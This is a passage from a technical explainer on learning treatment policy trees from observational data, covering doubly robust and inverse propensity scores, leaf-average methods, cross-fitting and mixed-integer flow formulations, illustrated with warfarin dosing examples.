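Dividing by a small propensity makes the last two estimates unstable. In Knaus's Swiss data, the smallest estimated chance of being sent on a computer course was 0.003. A person with that chance who took the course would count as more than 300 people. The doubly robust score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its last term contains the squared error of the outcome model, which is small if the model is decent, whereas inverse propensity weighting uses the squared outcome itself.

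With 100 patients like the invented one and the correct propensity, the standard error is 0.15 for inverse propensity weighting and 0.11 for the doubly robust estimate. The direct method's standard error is zero because every patient has the same prediction, but its estimate is always 0.1 too high. The direct and doubly robust estimates are about equally accurate with 100 such patients, but with 1,000 the doubly robust estimate would usually be much closer to the truth. This comparison slightly favours the direct method because the formulas leave out the variation that comes from fitting the outcome model.

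Double robustness also gives little protection if both models are badly wrong. Suppose the analyst estimates a propensity of 0.02 when the true one is 0.2. Then δ is −9, and the average doubly robust score for the invented patients is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is impossible for an outcome between 0 and 1. The direct method would still be off by only 0.1.

If both models are merely imprecise, the product of their errors shrinks faster than either error as records accumulate. This helps because flexible machine learning methods often learn slowly. If each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, halving it takes 16 times as many records. The product of the two errors then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many. According to Knaus, this is why analysts can use machine learning for both models and still estimate average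 outcomes at the usual statistical rate. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) proved in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* that the same advantage carries over to the policies that analysts learn from the scores.

### How the scores do in experiments

Dudík and colleagues tested the scores on nine public classification datasets. They turned these into policy problems by picking one label at random for each example and revealing only whether that label was right. The direct method, using a linear model, had a much larger bias than the other two. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimate were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate varied less. However, the researchers knew the propensities exactly because they had picked the labels at random, and analysts working from medical or welfare records almost never know them exactly.

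Jo and colleagues tested double robustness with estimated propensities. They generated artificial data with two treatments and learned trees with one test from 500 records at a time. They used an accurate and a deliberately worse outcome model, and a better and a worse propensity model. The direct method chose the right treatment for 75% of new people with the accurate outcome model and 53% with the worse one, which is barely better than guessing. The doubly robust trees were right for 75% with the two better models, 74% when only the outcome model was worse, 73% when only the propensity model was worse, and 67% when both were. Inverse propensity weighting was right for 66% or 64%, depending on the propensity model. Results varied widely between samples, with standard deviations of ten percentage points or more, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

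The differences were smaller on the warfarin data. With inverse propensity weighting, trees of depth two gave the right dose to 77% of new patients, compared with 79% for the direct method and 80% for doubly robust scores. The standard deviations were about six percentage points.

Jo and colleagues also found that the direct method estimated the true average outcomes most accurately in the warfarin data, even though doubly robust scores generally led to better trees. They attribute this to extremely low propensities in some of the simulated records. The best score for choosing a tree may therefore not be the best for predicting its outcomes in a hospital. This is plausible because choosing a tree only requires ranking the trees correctly, and an error that affects all the good trees equally doesn't change their ranking.

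### Why not average the outcomes in each leaf?

Fitting two extra models seems like a lot of trouble when a tree already sorts people into groups. A simpler approach is to look at the people in each leaf who received the treatment that the leaf assigns, and average their outcomes. Kallus estimates a tree's value in this way:

Q̂(π) = Σ over leaves of (share of people in the leaf) × (average outcome of those in the leaf who received its treatment)

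Kallus avoided propensities because estimating them either depends heavily on choosing the right form of model or, with more flexible methods, can give biased and variable results. Dividing by the estimates makes these errors worse.

The leaf averages are right if, within each leaf, the treatment people received was unrelated to their features (K ⊥ X | X ∈ leaf). This condition holds in a trial that gives everyone the same chance of each treatment. It also holds if everybody in a leaf has identical features, because treatment can't vary with features that don't vary. Kallus says the condition requires a "sufficiently fine" partition, and acknowledges that there may be no finite partition that truly satisfies it.

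The tree therefore has two conflicting purposes. Fair comparisons need many small leaves, while a readable tree has only a few large ones. In Kallus's warfarin experiment, the method that kept splitting produced trees of depth 9 to 13, and a tree of depth 9 can have 512 leaves. Small leaves also contain few patients, so their averages are noisy. To reduce this noise, Kallus combined many deep trees into a forest, which is not readable.

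### A tree that splits on noise

Jo and colleagues show what can go wrong in a short tree, using the earlier example, in which half the patients are healthy and half are sick. The treatment lowers a healthy patient's outcome from 1 to 0.8 and raises a sick patient's from 0 to 0.2, and doctors treated 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The full example also has a second yes-or-no feature that is pure noise, such as whether the patient's record number is odd.

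The best tree with one test splits on sickness and treats only the sick, and its value is 0.6. A tree that splits on the record number has a value of 0.5 whatever treatment each leaf assigns, because half of the people in each leaf are healthy and half are sick.

To see what the leaf averages would be, take 100 patients with odd record numbers, of whom 50 are healthy and 50 sick. The untreated ones are 45 healthy patients with an outcome of 1 and 5 sick patients with an outcome of 0:

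(45 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 50 = 0.9

The treated ones are 5 healthy patients with an outcome of 0.8 and 45 sick patients with an outcome of 0.2:

(5 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.26

The averages are the same among patients with even record numbers. Since 0.9 is higher than 0.26, an analyst who relies on leaf averages would treat nobody in either leaf and estimate the tree's value as 0.9. For the split on sickness, the same analyst would correctly get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The analyst would choose the useless tree because of an estimate that no policy could achieve.

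The problem is that the split on sickness satisfies Kallus's condition but the split on record numbers does not, and a method that searches for the highest estimate will find the trees whose estimates are too high. Collecting more records would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact population averages. A deeper tree would not help either, because the best policy needs only one test. Jo and colleagues conclude that the method may fail unless every tree in the search satisfies the condition.

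Inverse propensity weighting correctly estimates the value of both trees. Among 100 patients, the policy of treating nobody matches the records of 45 healthy patients, each with an outcome of 1 and a propensity of 0.9, and 5 sick patients with an outcome of 0. Its estimated value is (45 × 1 / 0.9 + 0) / 100 = 0.5. The policy of treating only the sick matches the same 45 healthy patients and 45 sick patients with an average outcome of 0.2 and a propensity of 0.9, so its estimated value is (45 × 1 / 0.9 + 45 × 0.2 / 0.9) / 100 = 0.6. Because the propensities adjust for sickness, the comparison is fair even when a short tree doesn't test for it.

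### A penalty for bad predictions

Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru (2019), in *Optimal Prescriptive Trees*, also start from leaf averages but add a penalty. According to Jo and colleagues, they put the failures of Kallus's method down to poor estimates of the outcomes in the leaves. Their method therefore subtracts points from a tree if people in the same leaf who received the same treatment had very different outcomes:

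θ × (estimated value from leaf averages) − (1 − θ) × Σ_i (Y_i − Ŷ_i)²

Here Ŷ_i is the average outcome among people in person i's leaf who received the same treatment as person i. The analyst chooses θ between 0 and 1, and a smaller θ means a heavier penalty.

The penalty can correct the choice of tree in the first example. When the tree splits on sickness, everybody in a leaf who received the same treatment has the same outcome, so the penalty is zero. When the tree splits on record numbers, healthy and sick patients share a leaf and the squared errors average 0.061 per person. If the penalty is also an average per person, the tree that splits on sickness is chosen whenever θ is below about 0.17.

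Jo and colleagues then change the example by adding 1 to the outcome of everyone for whom the second feature is 0. The feature now helps predict the outcome, as age would if younger patients did better whatever their treatment. It still has no bearing on who should be treated, because it changes both potential outcomes by the same amount. The best tree with one test still splits on sickness, and its value is now 1.1, compared with 1.0 for treating nobody.

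| Split on | Estimated value from leaf averages | True value | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Age | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.061 |

Splitting on age now gives both a higher estimated value and a smaller penalty, so the method chooses the worse tree for every setting of θ. The penalty favours features that predict outcomes, which suits a risk tree better than a policy tree.

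### Do leaf averages fail in practice?

The examples are artificial, and leaf averages did well in Kallus's own experiments. Kallus used the records of 5,410 warfarin patients, which include each patient's correct dose, and simulated past prescriptions that depended on body mass index. The leaf-average methods got the share of wrong doses below 40% with about 200 records, whereas predicting outcomes with a separate linear regression for each dose required about 1,300.

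Jo and colleagues also used warfarin data but got very different results. When the simulated past doses were random, Kallus's method did about as well as theirs. When the past doses came from slightly distorted versions of the published dosing formula, Kallus's method gave the right dose to only 51% of new patients, and the version with the penalty to 48%. Giving every patient the same dose would have been right for about 63%.

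The difference probably comes from how the researchers simulated the doctors. Kallus's doctors prescribed fairly haphazardly because they relied on body mass index, which is only one of many things that affect the right dose. The doctors in the later study usually got the dose right, so the patients who received a given dose were mostly those who needed it, and almost any dose looks good in such records. Real doctors are presumably more like those in the later study, so leaf averages seem most likely to mislead where past decisions were sensible.

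The result for the penalised method calls for some caution because Jo and colleagues could not find public code for the search algorithm that Bertsimas and colleagues used. They wrote their own mixed-integer version, which often ran out of time before it found the best tree. Kallus's method found its best tree every time, so an incomplete search can't explain its poor results.

*Optimal Policy Trees* (2020) also concludes that estimating outcomes should be kept separate from searching for a policy. It first estimates the outcomes using methods from causal inference, then looks for the best tree. Its search doesn't use mixed-integer optimisation, so the argument for treatment scores doesn't depend on the search method.

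### What happens with enough data

Jo and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the tree with the highest average score really is the best tree of its depth. The proof assumes conditional exchangeability, positivity and a finite number of possible feature values, so analysts have to sort continuous features such as weight into ranges. For inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust scores, it also assumes bounded outcomes and estimated propensities above zero. The analyst must fit the outcome and propensity models on a separate sample, and both samples must grow. The remaining condition depends on the score:

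- For the direct method, ν̂ must converge to ν for every treatment and every combination of features.
- For inverse propensity weighting, μ̂ must converge to μ in the same way.
- For the doubly robust score, either one is enough. The other model can converge to the wrong answer, as long as it settles on something bounded.

Under these conditions, the highest estimated value of any tree converges to the highest true value with probability one. Once the sample is large enough, every tree with the highest estimated value also has the highest true value.

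For any single tree, the average score converges to the tree's true value by the law of large numbers. With finitely many feature values, there are finitely many trees of a given depth, so the largest error across all of them also shrinks to zero. The best trees exceed the next best in value by a fixed amount, so once every error is smaller than half that amount, an inferior tree can no longer have the highest average score. The leaf-average methods have no such guarantee, because the error for a tree that splits on record numbers stays at 0.4 however many records there are.

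The result doesn't establish how many records a hospital needs. If two trees are almost equally good, it could take an enormous number of records to tell them apart, although choosing the wrong one would then do little harm. The result also assumes that the search finds the tree with the highest score, which any exact method can do. It doesn't help if exchangeability fails, because more data would then only make the wrong answer more precise.

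### Keeping the data separate

The analyst must fit the models on a separate sample because a flexible outcome model can partly memorise the people it learned from. For the invented patient, who did well on the low dose, such a model might predict a low-dose outcome of 1. The difference between the recorded and predicted outcomes would then be zero, and the doubly robust score would be 1 instead of 2.6. If this happened for everybody, the correction would vanish, leaving only the direct method with a bad model. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023), which applies policy trees to a programme encouraging immigrants to naturalise, calls this problem own-observation bias.

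Cross-fitting gives every person a score from models that were fitted without that person's own outcome. Using half of the records for the models and the other half for the tree would also keep the two separate, but it would waste data. In Knaus's description of cross-fitting, the analyst divides the records at random into several parts of similar size, say five. The analyst fits the models on four parts and uses them to calculate scores for the people in the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been left out once.

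According to *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), analysts who use cross-fitting can compute the scores with black-box models, as long as the predictions are accurate enough. Even an easily read policy tree may therefore depend on scores from black-box models.

In their experiments, Jo and colleagues departed from their own theory by using the same training records to fit the models and to choose the tree. They tested the finished trees on separate people, so the accuracy figures are fair, but cross-fitting might have produced somewhat better trees.

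The winning tree's average score tends to overstate its value, even with cross-fitted scores, because the analyst chose that tree for its high average. Suppose 20 trees all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.54 on average. An optimiser in effect compares a huge number of trees, so the overstatement could be considerable.

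The analyst has to judge the tree on people whose data were not used to choose it. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) describes a version of cross-fitting that does this. For each part of the data, the software learns the policy, the outcome model and the propensity model from the other parts, then calculates doubly robust scores for the people it left out. With five parts, though, this produces five trees that may differ, so the average score describes how well the learning procedure works, not the value of any one tree. A hospital that wants a figure for the exact tree on its printed card should set some patients aside at the start.

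Kallus proposes judging the finished policy by matching, which requires no models. For each test patient, the analyst finds the most similar patients who received each of the other treatments and uses their outcomes in place of the test patient's unknown outcomes under those treatments. The analyst then leaves all of these patients out of the training data. If the matches are exact, the estimate is unbiased, but good matches can be scarce. In data on 2,935 people, 185 of whom had been through a job-training programme, Kallus set aside 55 closely matched pairs. Within pairs, earnings in the two years before the programme differed by an average of only $12 and $17. But people with close matches may not be typical, so the estimate may apply to a somewhat different population from the one the policy is meant for.

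## How is the search for the best tree written as a mixed-integer program?

Treatment scores make it easy to judge any one tree, but finding the best tree is harder because there are far too many candidates to try once trees have more than a few tests.

### How many trees there are

Suppose the records contain ten yes-or-no features and doctors choose among three doses. A full tree of depth two has three tests, each of which can use any of the ten features, and four leaves, each of which can give any of the three doses. That makes 10³ × 3⁴ = 81,000 trees. A computer can skip most of them because, once the tests are fixed, it can add up the scores of the people in each leaf and give that leaf its best dose. Only 10³ = 1,000 combinations of tests remain, and about a fifth of those are pointless because they repeat a test on the same path.

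A computer can try 1,000 combinations almost instantly, but a full tree of depth three has seven tests and 10⁷ combinations, and one of depth four has fifteen tests and 10¹⁵. Features such as weight add more combinations because a test can split them at many thresholds. In *RS-ORT*, Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025) calculate that a dataset on concrete with 1,030 rows and eight features allows up to 139 billion combinations of features and thresholds at depth two.

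Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, gave the classic proof that the general problem is hard. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most researchers believe none exists. The proof is about a slightly different kind of tree from a policy tree. Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, describe the goal as identifying each item in a set with the fewest tests on average, as a doctor might narrow down a diagnosis.

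Fitting a tree to labelled data is a separate problem, but also a hard one. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a tree of a given size or depth can represent a dataset. According to *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024), learning a small tree is still NP-hard when the tree may get 1% of cases wrong.

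These results carry over to policy trees because classification is a special case of policy learning. If each person's score is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label, the tree with the highest average score is the most accurate classifier. A method that could always find the best policy tree quickly could therefore also find the best classification tree quickly.

A tree of depth two isn't hard to find when there are only ten yes-or-no features, but the search gets harder as the tree grows. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) reports that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (a standard conjecture), any algorithm for finding the smallest tree has a worst-case running time equal to the input's size raised to a power that grows in proportion to the tree's size. Trying every combination of tests scales in much the same way, so no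 method can do fundamentally better on every dataset. Exact methods are still useful because real datasets are usually much easier than the worst case.

### Choosing one test at a time

Most software avoids the full search by growing trees greedily. CART, the best-known method of this kind, picks the test that looks best on its own, divides the people into two groups and repeats the process in each group, without revising earlier tests. Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that choosing the locally best split at each node often leads to a suboptimal tree.

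In an invented example with 100 patients, a treatment works only for those with exactly one of two gene variants, A and B. The outcome is 1 for a patient who gets the right option, treatment or no treatment, and 0 otherwise.

| Gene variants | Patients | Over 65 | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 25 | 15 | Treat |
| B only | 25 | 15 | Treat |
| Both | 25 | 10 | Don't treat |
| Neither | 25 | 10 | Don't treat |

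A greedy method first compares single tests. Splitting on variant A doesn't help, because half the patients on each side need the treatment, so any policy based on that split gets 50 of the 100 right. The same is true of variant B. Splitting on age and treating the over-65s gets 60 right, so the greedy method puts age at the top. It then has one test left on each path. Among the over-65s, 15 of the 25 patients with variant A need the treatment, and so do 15 of the 25 without it, so testing for A changes nothing. Testing for B doesn't help either, and the final tree still gets only 60 right.

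The best tree of depth two tests for A at the top and for B on both sides, and gets all 100 right. The greedy method misses it because neither variant is informative without the other. A method that looked two tests ahead would find this tree, but would fail on a similar example with three variants.

Real data are rarely this difficult for greedy methods. In *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2021) attribute the popularity of these methods partly to their speed and high quality. But they object that the methods come with no guarantee, so a user can't tell whether a greedy tree is nearly optimal or, as in this example, far from it.

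### Writing choices as zeros and ones

An optimisation problem consists of variables to choose, an objective to maximise and constraints that the choices must satisfy. In a linear problem, the objective and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Mixed-integer optimisation (MIO) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. Most of these are 0 or 1 and stand for yes-or-no choices.

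Linear constraints on 0-1 variables can express logic. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ each equal 1 if a particular choice is made and 0 otherwise. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1 means that exactly one of the two choices is made, and *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ means that the first can't be made without the second. The model of a policy tree needs little more than these two patterns. Researchers write constraints that define a valid tree and an objective that ranks the valid trees, then pass the problem to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi.

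A small problem shows how a solver works. A hospital has 10 hours of nursing time for home visits and three patients who could use them. The patients need 6, 5 and 5 hours, and their estimated benefits are 10, 9 and 6 points. A patient who gets only some of the hours doesn't benefit. With *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ equal to 1 for patients who get visits, the problem is:

maximise 10*x*₁ + 9*x*₂ + 6*x*₃

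subject to 6*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 5*x*₃ ≤ 10, with each variable 0 or 1

The solver starts with the continuous relaxation, an easier problem in which the variables can take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows every plan that the original problem allows, plus some impossible ones, so its best value is an upper bound on the true best value.

The standard method, branch and bound, solves the relaxation and picks a variable with a fractional value. It then creates two smaller problems, one with that variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and treats each the same way.

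| Step | Variables already set | Best relaxed solution | Bound | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | *x*₁ = 5/6, *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 0 | 17.33 | Branches on *x*₁ |
| 2 | *x*₁ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1, *x*₃ = 1 | 15 | Keeps this plan as the best so far |
| 3 | *x*₁ = 1 | *x*₂ = 0.8, *x*₃ = 0 | 17.2 | Branches on *x*₂ |
| 4 | *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1 | None, because it needs 11 hours | None | Discards the branch |
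| 5 | *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₃ = 0.8 | 14.8 | Discards the branch |

In step 5 the solver can discard the branch without finishing it, because even if fractional visits were allowed, the best plan there would be worth only 14.8, less than the 15 already found. The solver has now proved that the best plan is to visit the second and third patients.

The optimality gap is the difference between the value of the best solution found so far and the proven bound. After step 3 the gap is 17.2 − 15 = 2.2 points, or about 15% of the best value found. If the hospital stopped the solver then, it would have a usable plan and know that no other plan could beat it by more than 2.2 points. After step 5 the gap is zero.

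With three variables there are only eight combinations, so the saving is trivial. In a large problem, a single discarded branch can contain billions of combinations. In the worst case, though, branch and bound discards almost nothing and tries nearly every combination.

### What a proof of optimality covers

A gap of zero means that no other tree allowed by the model has a higher average treatment score on the records used. Jo and colleagues call such a tree optimal in-sample, and this is the only kind of optimality the solver proves. They call a tree optimal out-of-sample if it is best for the whole population, which is what a hospital cares about.

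A tree can be optimal on the data used to fit it and still be a bad policy. If the scores are wrong, perhaps because doctors didn't record frailty, the solver will find the best tree for those wrong scores. Even with good scores, the best tree for 500 patients may partly reflect chance patterns among them, especially if it is deep. In *Learning Optimal Classification Trees*, Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2020) tested classification trees on a dataset with 122 records. With their best method, trees of depth two classified 92.3% of new cases correctly, compared with 91% to 91.6% for trees of depths three to five.

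The same experiments suggest that a better search often helps with new cases. The researchers compared four MIO methods on eight datasets at four depths. Leaving out ties, their two new methods were the most accurate on new data in 13 of the 32 combinations, and the two older methods were in 8. The advantage is modest and comes from classification, where the labels are known. When treatment scores are noisy, a solver has more chance patterns to fit.

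### Tight and loose models

Two MIO models can describe the same trees but have very different relaxations. When a relaxation is tight, its best value is close to the true best value, so the solver can discard branches early that it would have to keep splitting if the bound were higher. According to Justin and colleagues, the tightness of the relaxation is often a better predictor of how hard a problem is than the number of variables or constraints.

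One example comes from regression, where the task is to predict an outcome from only a few of many candidate features. Early MIO models could handle dozens of candidates, or at most the low hundreds. A tighter model of the same problem raised the limit to between several hundred and a few thousand.

The early regression models were loose because they used big-M constraints. A big-M constraint contains a constant, M, that is large enough to switch the constraint off when some 0-1 variable is 0. The first well-known MIO model for decision trees, which Bertsimas and Dunn published in 2017 for classification, also used them. Aghaei and colleagues write out a simplified version. Let *L* be the number of errors in a leaf, *N* the number of people who reach it and *N*(*k*) the number of those whose correct label is *k*. The variable *w*(*k*) is 1 if the leaf predicts label *k*. Then, for every label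 *k*:

*L* ≥ *N* − *N*(*k*) − M(1 − *w*(*k*))

M is the total number of records. If the leaf predicts *k*, the last term is zero, and *L* must be at least the number of people with other labels. If the leaf predicts something else, the right side is zero or negative, so the constraint has no effect.

These constraints count errors correctly when *w*(*k*) is 0 or 1, but the relaxation also allows fractions. Suppose all 100 people in the records reach the same leaf, and half have each of two labels. Predicting either label gets 50 of them wrong. If *w* is ½ for both labels, however, each constraint becomes *L* ≥ 100 − 50 − 100 × ½ = 0, so the relaxation counts no errors. The resulting lower bound of zero doesn't help the solver, because the number of errors can never be negative.

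Aghaei and colleagues avoid this by counting correct predictions one person at a time. A variable *z*ᵢ is 1 if the leaf predicts person *i*'s label correctly, and the constraint is *z*ᵢ ≤ *w*(*k*), where *k* is that person's correct label. When both *w* variables are ½, each person counts as at most half correct, so the total is 50, the same as the best real prediction achieves.

The drawback is a larger model, because the leaf now needs a constraint for every person instead of one for every label. Tighter models are often larger, and a larger relaxation takes longer to solve. A 2019 model by Verwer and Zhang uses far fewer variables and constraints than Bertsimas and Dunn's but has a looser relaxation, and neither model was consistently better. Aghaei and colleagues proved that their model has a tighter relaxation than both, although its number of variables and constraints grows at the same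 rate as in Bertsimas and Dunn's.

In runs of up to an hour, the small, loose model ended with a gap of 100% on most of the larger problems, while the best version of the new model never had a gap above 20%. Its tight relaxation was one reason. Another was how it handles the larger datasets, where the relaxations became slow to solve. It leaves the constraints for individual people out of the main problem at first and adds them only when a proposed tree violates them.

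### From labels to treatments

Aghaei and colleagues introduced the flow formulation, which represents people as flowing through the tree. Each person enters at a source above the top node, passes from node to node and leaves through a sink. In the basic version, only correctly classified people flow through the tree, which keeps the model small.

A treatment policy must assign a treatment to everyone, so it can't use that shortcut. Aghaei and colleagues also give a version in which everyone flows through the tree to a sink, with a separate sink for each label. Jo and colleagues adapt this version to policies by replacing the labels with treatments and the count of correct labels with treatment scores. Kallus had already written an MIO model for policy trees, but it maximises leaf averages and so has the problems they bring.

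In a tree of depth two, node 1 is at the top, nodes 2 and 3 are below it, and nodes 4 to 7 are at the bottom. The left node below node *n* is 2*n*, and the right one is 2*n* + 1. The source, *s*, leads to node 1. Each treatment *k* has a sink, *t*ₖ, which people can reach from any node. The model has four groups of variables, all 0 or 1.

| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| *b*(*n*, *f*, θ) | node *n* tests whether feature *f* is at least θ |
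| *p*(*n*) | node *n* gives a treatment, so the tree stops there |
| *w*(*n*, *k*) | node *n* gives treatment *k* |
| *z*(*x*, *m* → *n*) | people with features *x* move from *m* to *n* |

The variables *b*, *p* and *w* describe the tree, and *z* describes the paths people take through it. People with identical features follow the same path, so Jo and colleagues use one set of *z* variables for each combination of features that occurs in the records.

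The objective is to maximise the total score:

Σₓ Σₙ Σₖ *z*(*x*, *n* → *t*ₖ) × Γ(*x*, *k*)

Here Γ(*x*, *k*) is the sum of the treatment scores Γ_i(*k*) of everyone with features *x*. Dividing the objective by the number of people would give the estimated policy value without changing which tree is best. The scores are fixed numbers, so the objective is linear whichever kind of score the analyst uses. It includes only the *z* variables that lead to sinks, where people are assigned to treatments.

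### The constraints

The first constraints make sure that the variables describe a proper tree. For every node *n* above the bottom row:

Σ_f Σ_θ *b*(*n*, *f*, θ) + *p*(*n*) + Σ *p*(*m*) = 1

The last sum covers every node *m* on the path from the top to *n*. Exactly one of three things must be true: the node tests one feature at one threshold, it gives a treatment, or the tree has already stopped at a node above it. Nodes in the bottom row can't test anything, so they have the same constraint without *b*:

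*p*(*n*) + Σ *p*(*m*) = 1

A node that gives a treatment must give exactly one, and any other node must give none:

Σₖ *w*(*n*, *k*) = *p*(*n*)

The next constraints keep track of people. Everybody enters the tree:

*z*(*x*, *s* → 1) = 1

Whoever arrives at a node must also leave it, by going left, going right or receiving a treatment. If *a*(*n*) is the node directly above *n* (or the source, for node 1), then:

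*z*(*x*, *a*(*n*) → *n*) = *z*(*x*, *n* → 2*n*) + *z*(*x*, *n* → 2*n* + 1) + Σₖ *z*(*x*, *n* → *t*ₖ)

At a bottom node, the left and right terms disappear because the only way out is through a sink.

People also have to go where the tests send them. They can go left only if the node tests a feature for which their value is below the threshold, and right only if it is at or above the threshold:

*z*(*x*, *n* → 2*n*) ≤ Σ *b*(*n*, *f*, θ), summed over all *f* and θ with *x*_f < θ

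*z*(*x*, *n* → 2*n* + 1) ≤ Σ *b*(*n*, *f*, θ), summed over all *f* and θ with *x*_f ≥ θ

Jo and colleagues write the second condition as *x*_f > θ, but this must be a slip, because a person whose value equalled the threshold would satisfy neither condition.

Finally, people can receive only the treatment that their node gives:

*z*(*x*, *n* → *t*ₖ) ≤ *w*(*n*, *k*)

This has to hold at every node, since the tree can stop before the bottom row.

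The flow formulation's constraints on going left and right also help make its relaxation tight. Suppose the relaxation spreads a node's test evenly over ten yes-or-no features, so that each *b* is 0.1, and a person has a "no" for five of them. In the flow formulation, at most 0.5 of that person can go left. Bertsimas and Dunn's version has a separate constraint for each feature that would send the person right, and each one only limits the amount going left to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Its relaxation can therefore send most of each person to whichever side has the better score, largely regardless of that person's features.

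Jo and colleagues point out that only *b* and *p* need to be restricted to whole numbers. Once these are 0 or 1, each person can follow only one path, and the best choice at each leaf is to give everyone the treatment with the highest total score there. The solver can therefore treat *w* and *z* as continuous and still get zeros and ones. With ten yes-or-no features and a tree of depth two, it has 30 *b* variables and 7 *p* variables to branch on, however many patients are in the records.

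### One patient's route

In the warfarin tree from earlier, node 1 tests for two copies of the A variant of VKORC1. A "no" leads left to node 2, which tests whether the patient weighs more than 100 kg, and a "yes" leads right to node 3, which tests for the CYP2C9 variants. Suppose the analyst has sorted weights into five levels, with level 5 for patients over 100 kg. Node 2 then checks whether the patient's level is at least 5.

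Each of the three tests sets one *b* variable to 1. The tree stops only in the bottom row, so *p*(4) to *p*(7) are 1 and *p*(1) to *p*(3) are 0. Nodes 4 and 6 give the medium dose, node 5 the high dose and node 7 the low dose, so *w*(4, medium), *w*(5, high), *w*(6, medium) and *w*(7, low) are 1.

Take a patient who doesn't have two copies of the A variant and weighs 82 kg, which is level 3.

1. The patient enters the tree, so *z*(*s* → 1) = 1.
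2. At node 1, the answer to the test is "no". The limit on going right is 0 and the limit on going left is 1. No treatment is available at this node, so the patient must go left, and *z*(1 → 2) = 1.
3. At node 2, the patient's level is 3, which is below the threshold of 5. The patient goes left again, and *z*(2 → 4) = 1.
4. Node 4 gives only the medium dose, so the patient leaves through that sink, and *z*(4 → *t*_medium) = 1.

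All the patient's other *z* variables are 0. The CYP2C9 result plays no part because the patient never reaches node 3.

The patient adds only their score for the medium dose to the objective. For the invented patient whose doubly robust scores were 2.6 for the low dose, 0.7 for the medium and 0.3 for the high, that is 0.7. Switching node 4 to the low dose would raise this to 2.6, but everyone else in the leaf would also get the low dose, so the solver switches only if the leaf's total score increases.

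The solver can also choose a smaller tree. If *p*(3) is 1, node 3 assigns a treatment without testing anything. The constraints then set *p*(6) and *p*(7) to 0, which removes nodes 6 and 7 from the tree.

### Why features come in levels

The model needs a separate variable *b* for every test a node could use, so someone has to list the possible thresholds before the search begins. This is easy for yes-or-no features, which have only one threshold. Weight, measured to a tenth of a kilogram, could have more than a thousand, and each would need its own variable at every node that can apply a test.

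Analysts therefore divide such features into a few levels. In the warfarin experiments, Jo and colleagues divided age, height and weight into five levels each, with roughly equal numbers of patients per level. They used ten levels for their simulated data. A feature with unordered categories, such as a patient's region, becomes a set of yes-or-no features, one for each category.

It is possible to leave the threshold open and let the solver choose any number. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues start from a model of this kind, based on Bertsimas and Dunn's work, in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. For a person to reach a leaf on the right side of a test with threshold *c*, the model requires:

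*x* ≥ *c* − (1 − *z*)

If *z* is 1, the person's value must be at least *c*. If *z* is 0, the constraint has no effect, because no threshold is above 1. This is a big-M constraint with M = 1, and like other big-M constraints it has a loose relaxation. For example, a person with a value of 0.3 should never go right when the threshold is 0.8, but the relaxation allows *z* = 0.5, since 0.3 ≥ 0.8 − 0.5. In the flow formulation, the analyst knows in advance which side of each listed threshold every person is on, so once the solver has settled on a test, nobody can go even partly the wrong way.

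Dividing each feature into levels also shrinks the search. Five levels have four thresholds between them, so the concrete dataset's eight features would allow 32 different tests. A depth-two tree has three tests, so there would be 32³ = 32,768 combinations instead of up to 139 billion.

Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues object that limiting splits to a fixed list of cut points sacrifices global optimality and often produces needlessly deep trees. They are right about optimality. If patients over 95 kg should get the high dose but the nearest cut points are 85 and 100, no tree in the model can use the right threshold, and the solver will still report an optimality gap of zero. A deeper tree can't recover the missing threshold either.

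Jo and colleagues found no loss of performance from using levels in their experiments. They suggest that levels may sometimes improve performance on new patients, because a tree with fewer thresholds to choose from has fewer chances to fit noise. Analysts can test the levels chosen for their own data by adding cut points to the existing ones and solving the problem again. The best average score on the training records cannot fall, and if it hardly rises, the original levels were probably fine enough.

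## Which extra variables do treatment scores bring in, and what do they cost?

In the notation of Justin and colleagues, learning a policy from treatment scores means solving

maximise Σᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *f* is the policy (earlier π), *x*ᵢ holds person *i*'s features, and *s*(*x*ᵢ, *k*) is that person's score for treatment *k* (earlier Γ_i(*k*)). The analyst has calculated all the scores, but the one that counts for each person depends on the policy, which the solver hasn't chosen yet. A linear objective can't contain the score of a treatment that is still unknown.

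Assignment variables get round this. For every person *i* and treatment *k*, the variable *z*(*i*, *k*) is 1 if the policy gives that person that treatment and 0 otherwise. The objective becomes

maximise Σᵢ Σₖ *s*(*x*ᵢ, *k*) *z*(*i*, *k*)

Each person has exactly one assignment variable equal to 1, so only the score for the assigned treatment counts. The scores are constants multiplying the variables, which makes the objective linear.

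Justin and colleagues warn that modelling the scores adds variables, which can make the problem harder. How much harder depends mainly on whether the solver has to branch on those variables, which it doesn't for a policy tree without side constraints.

### Four patients

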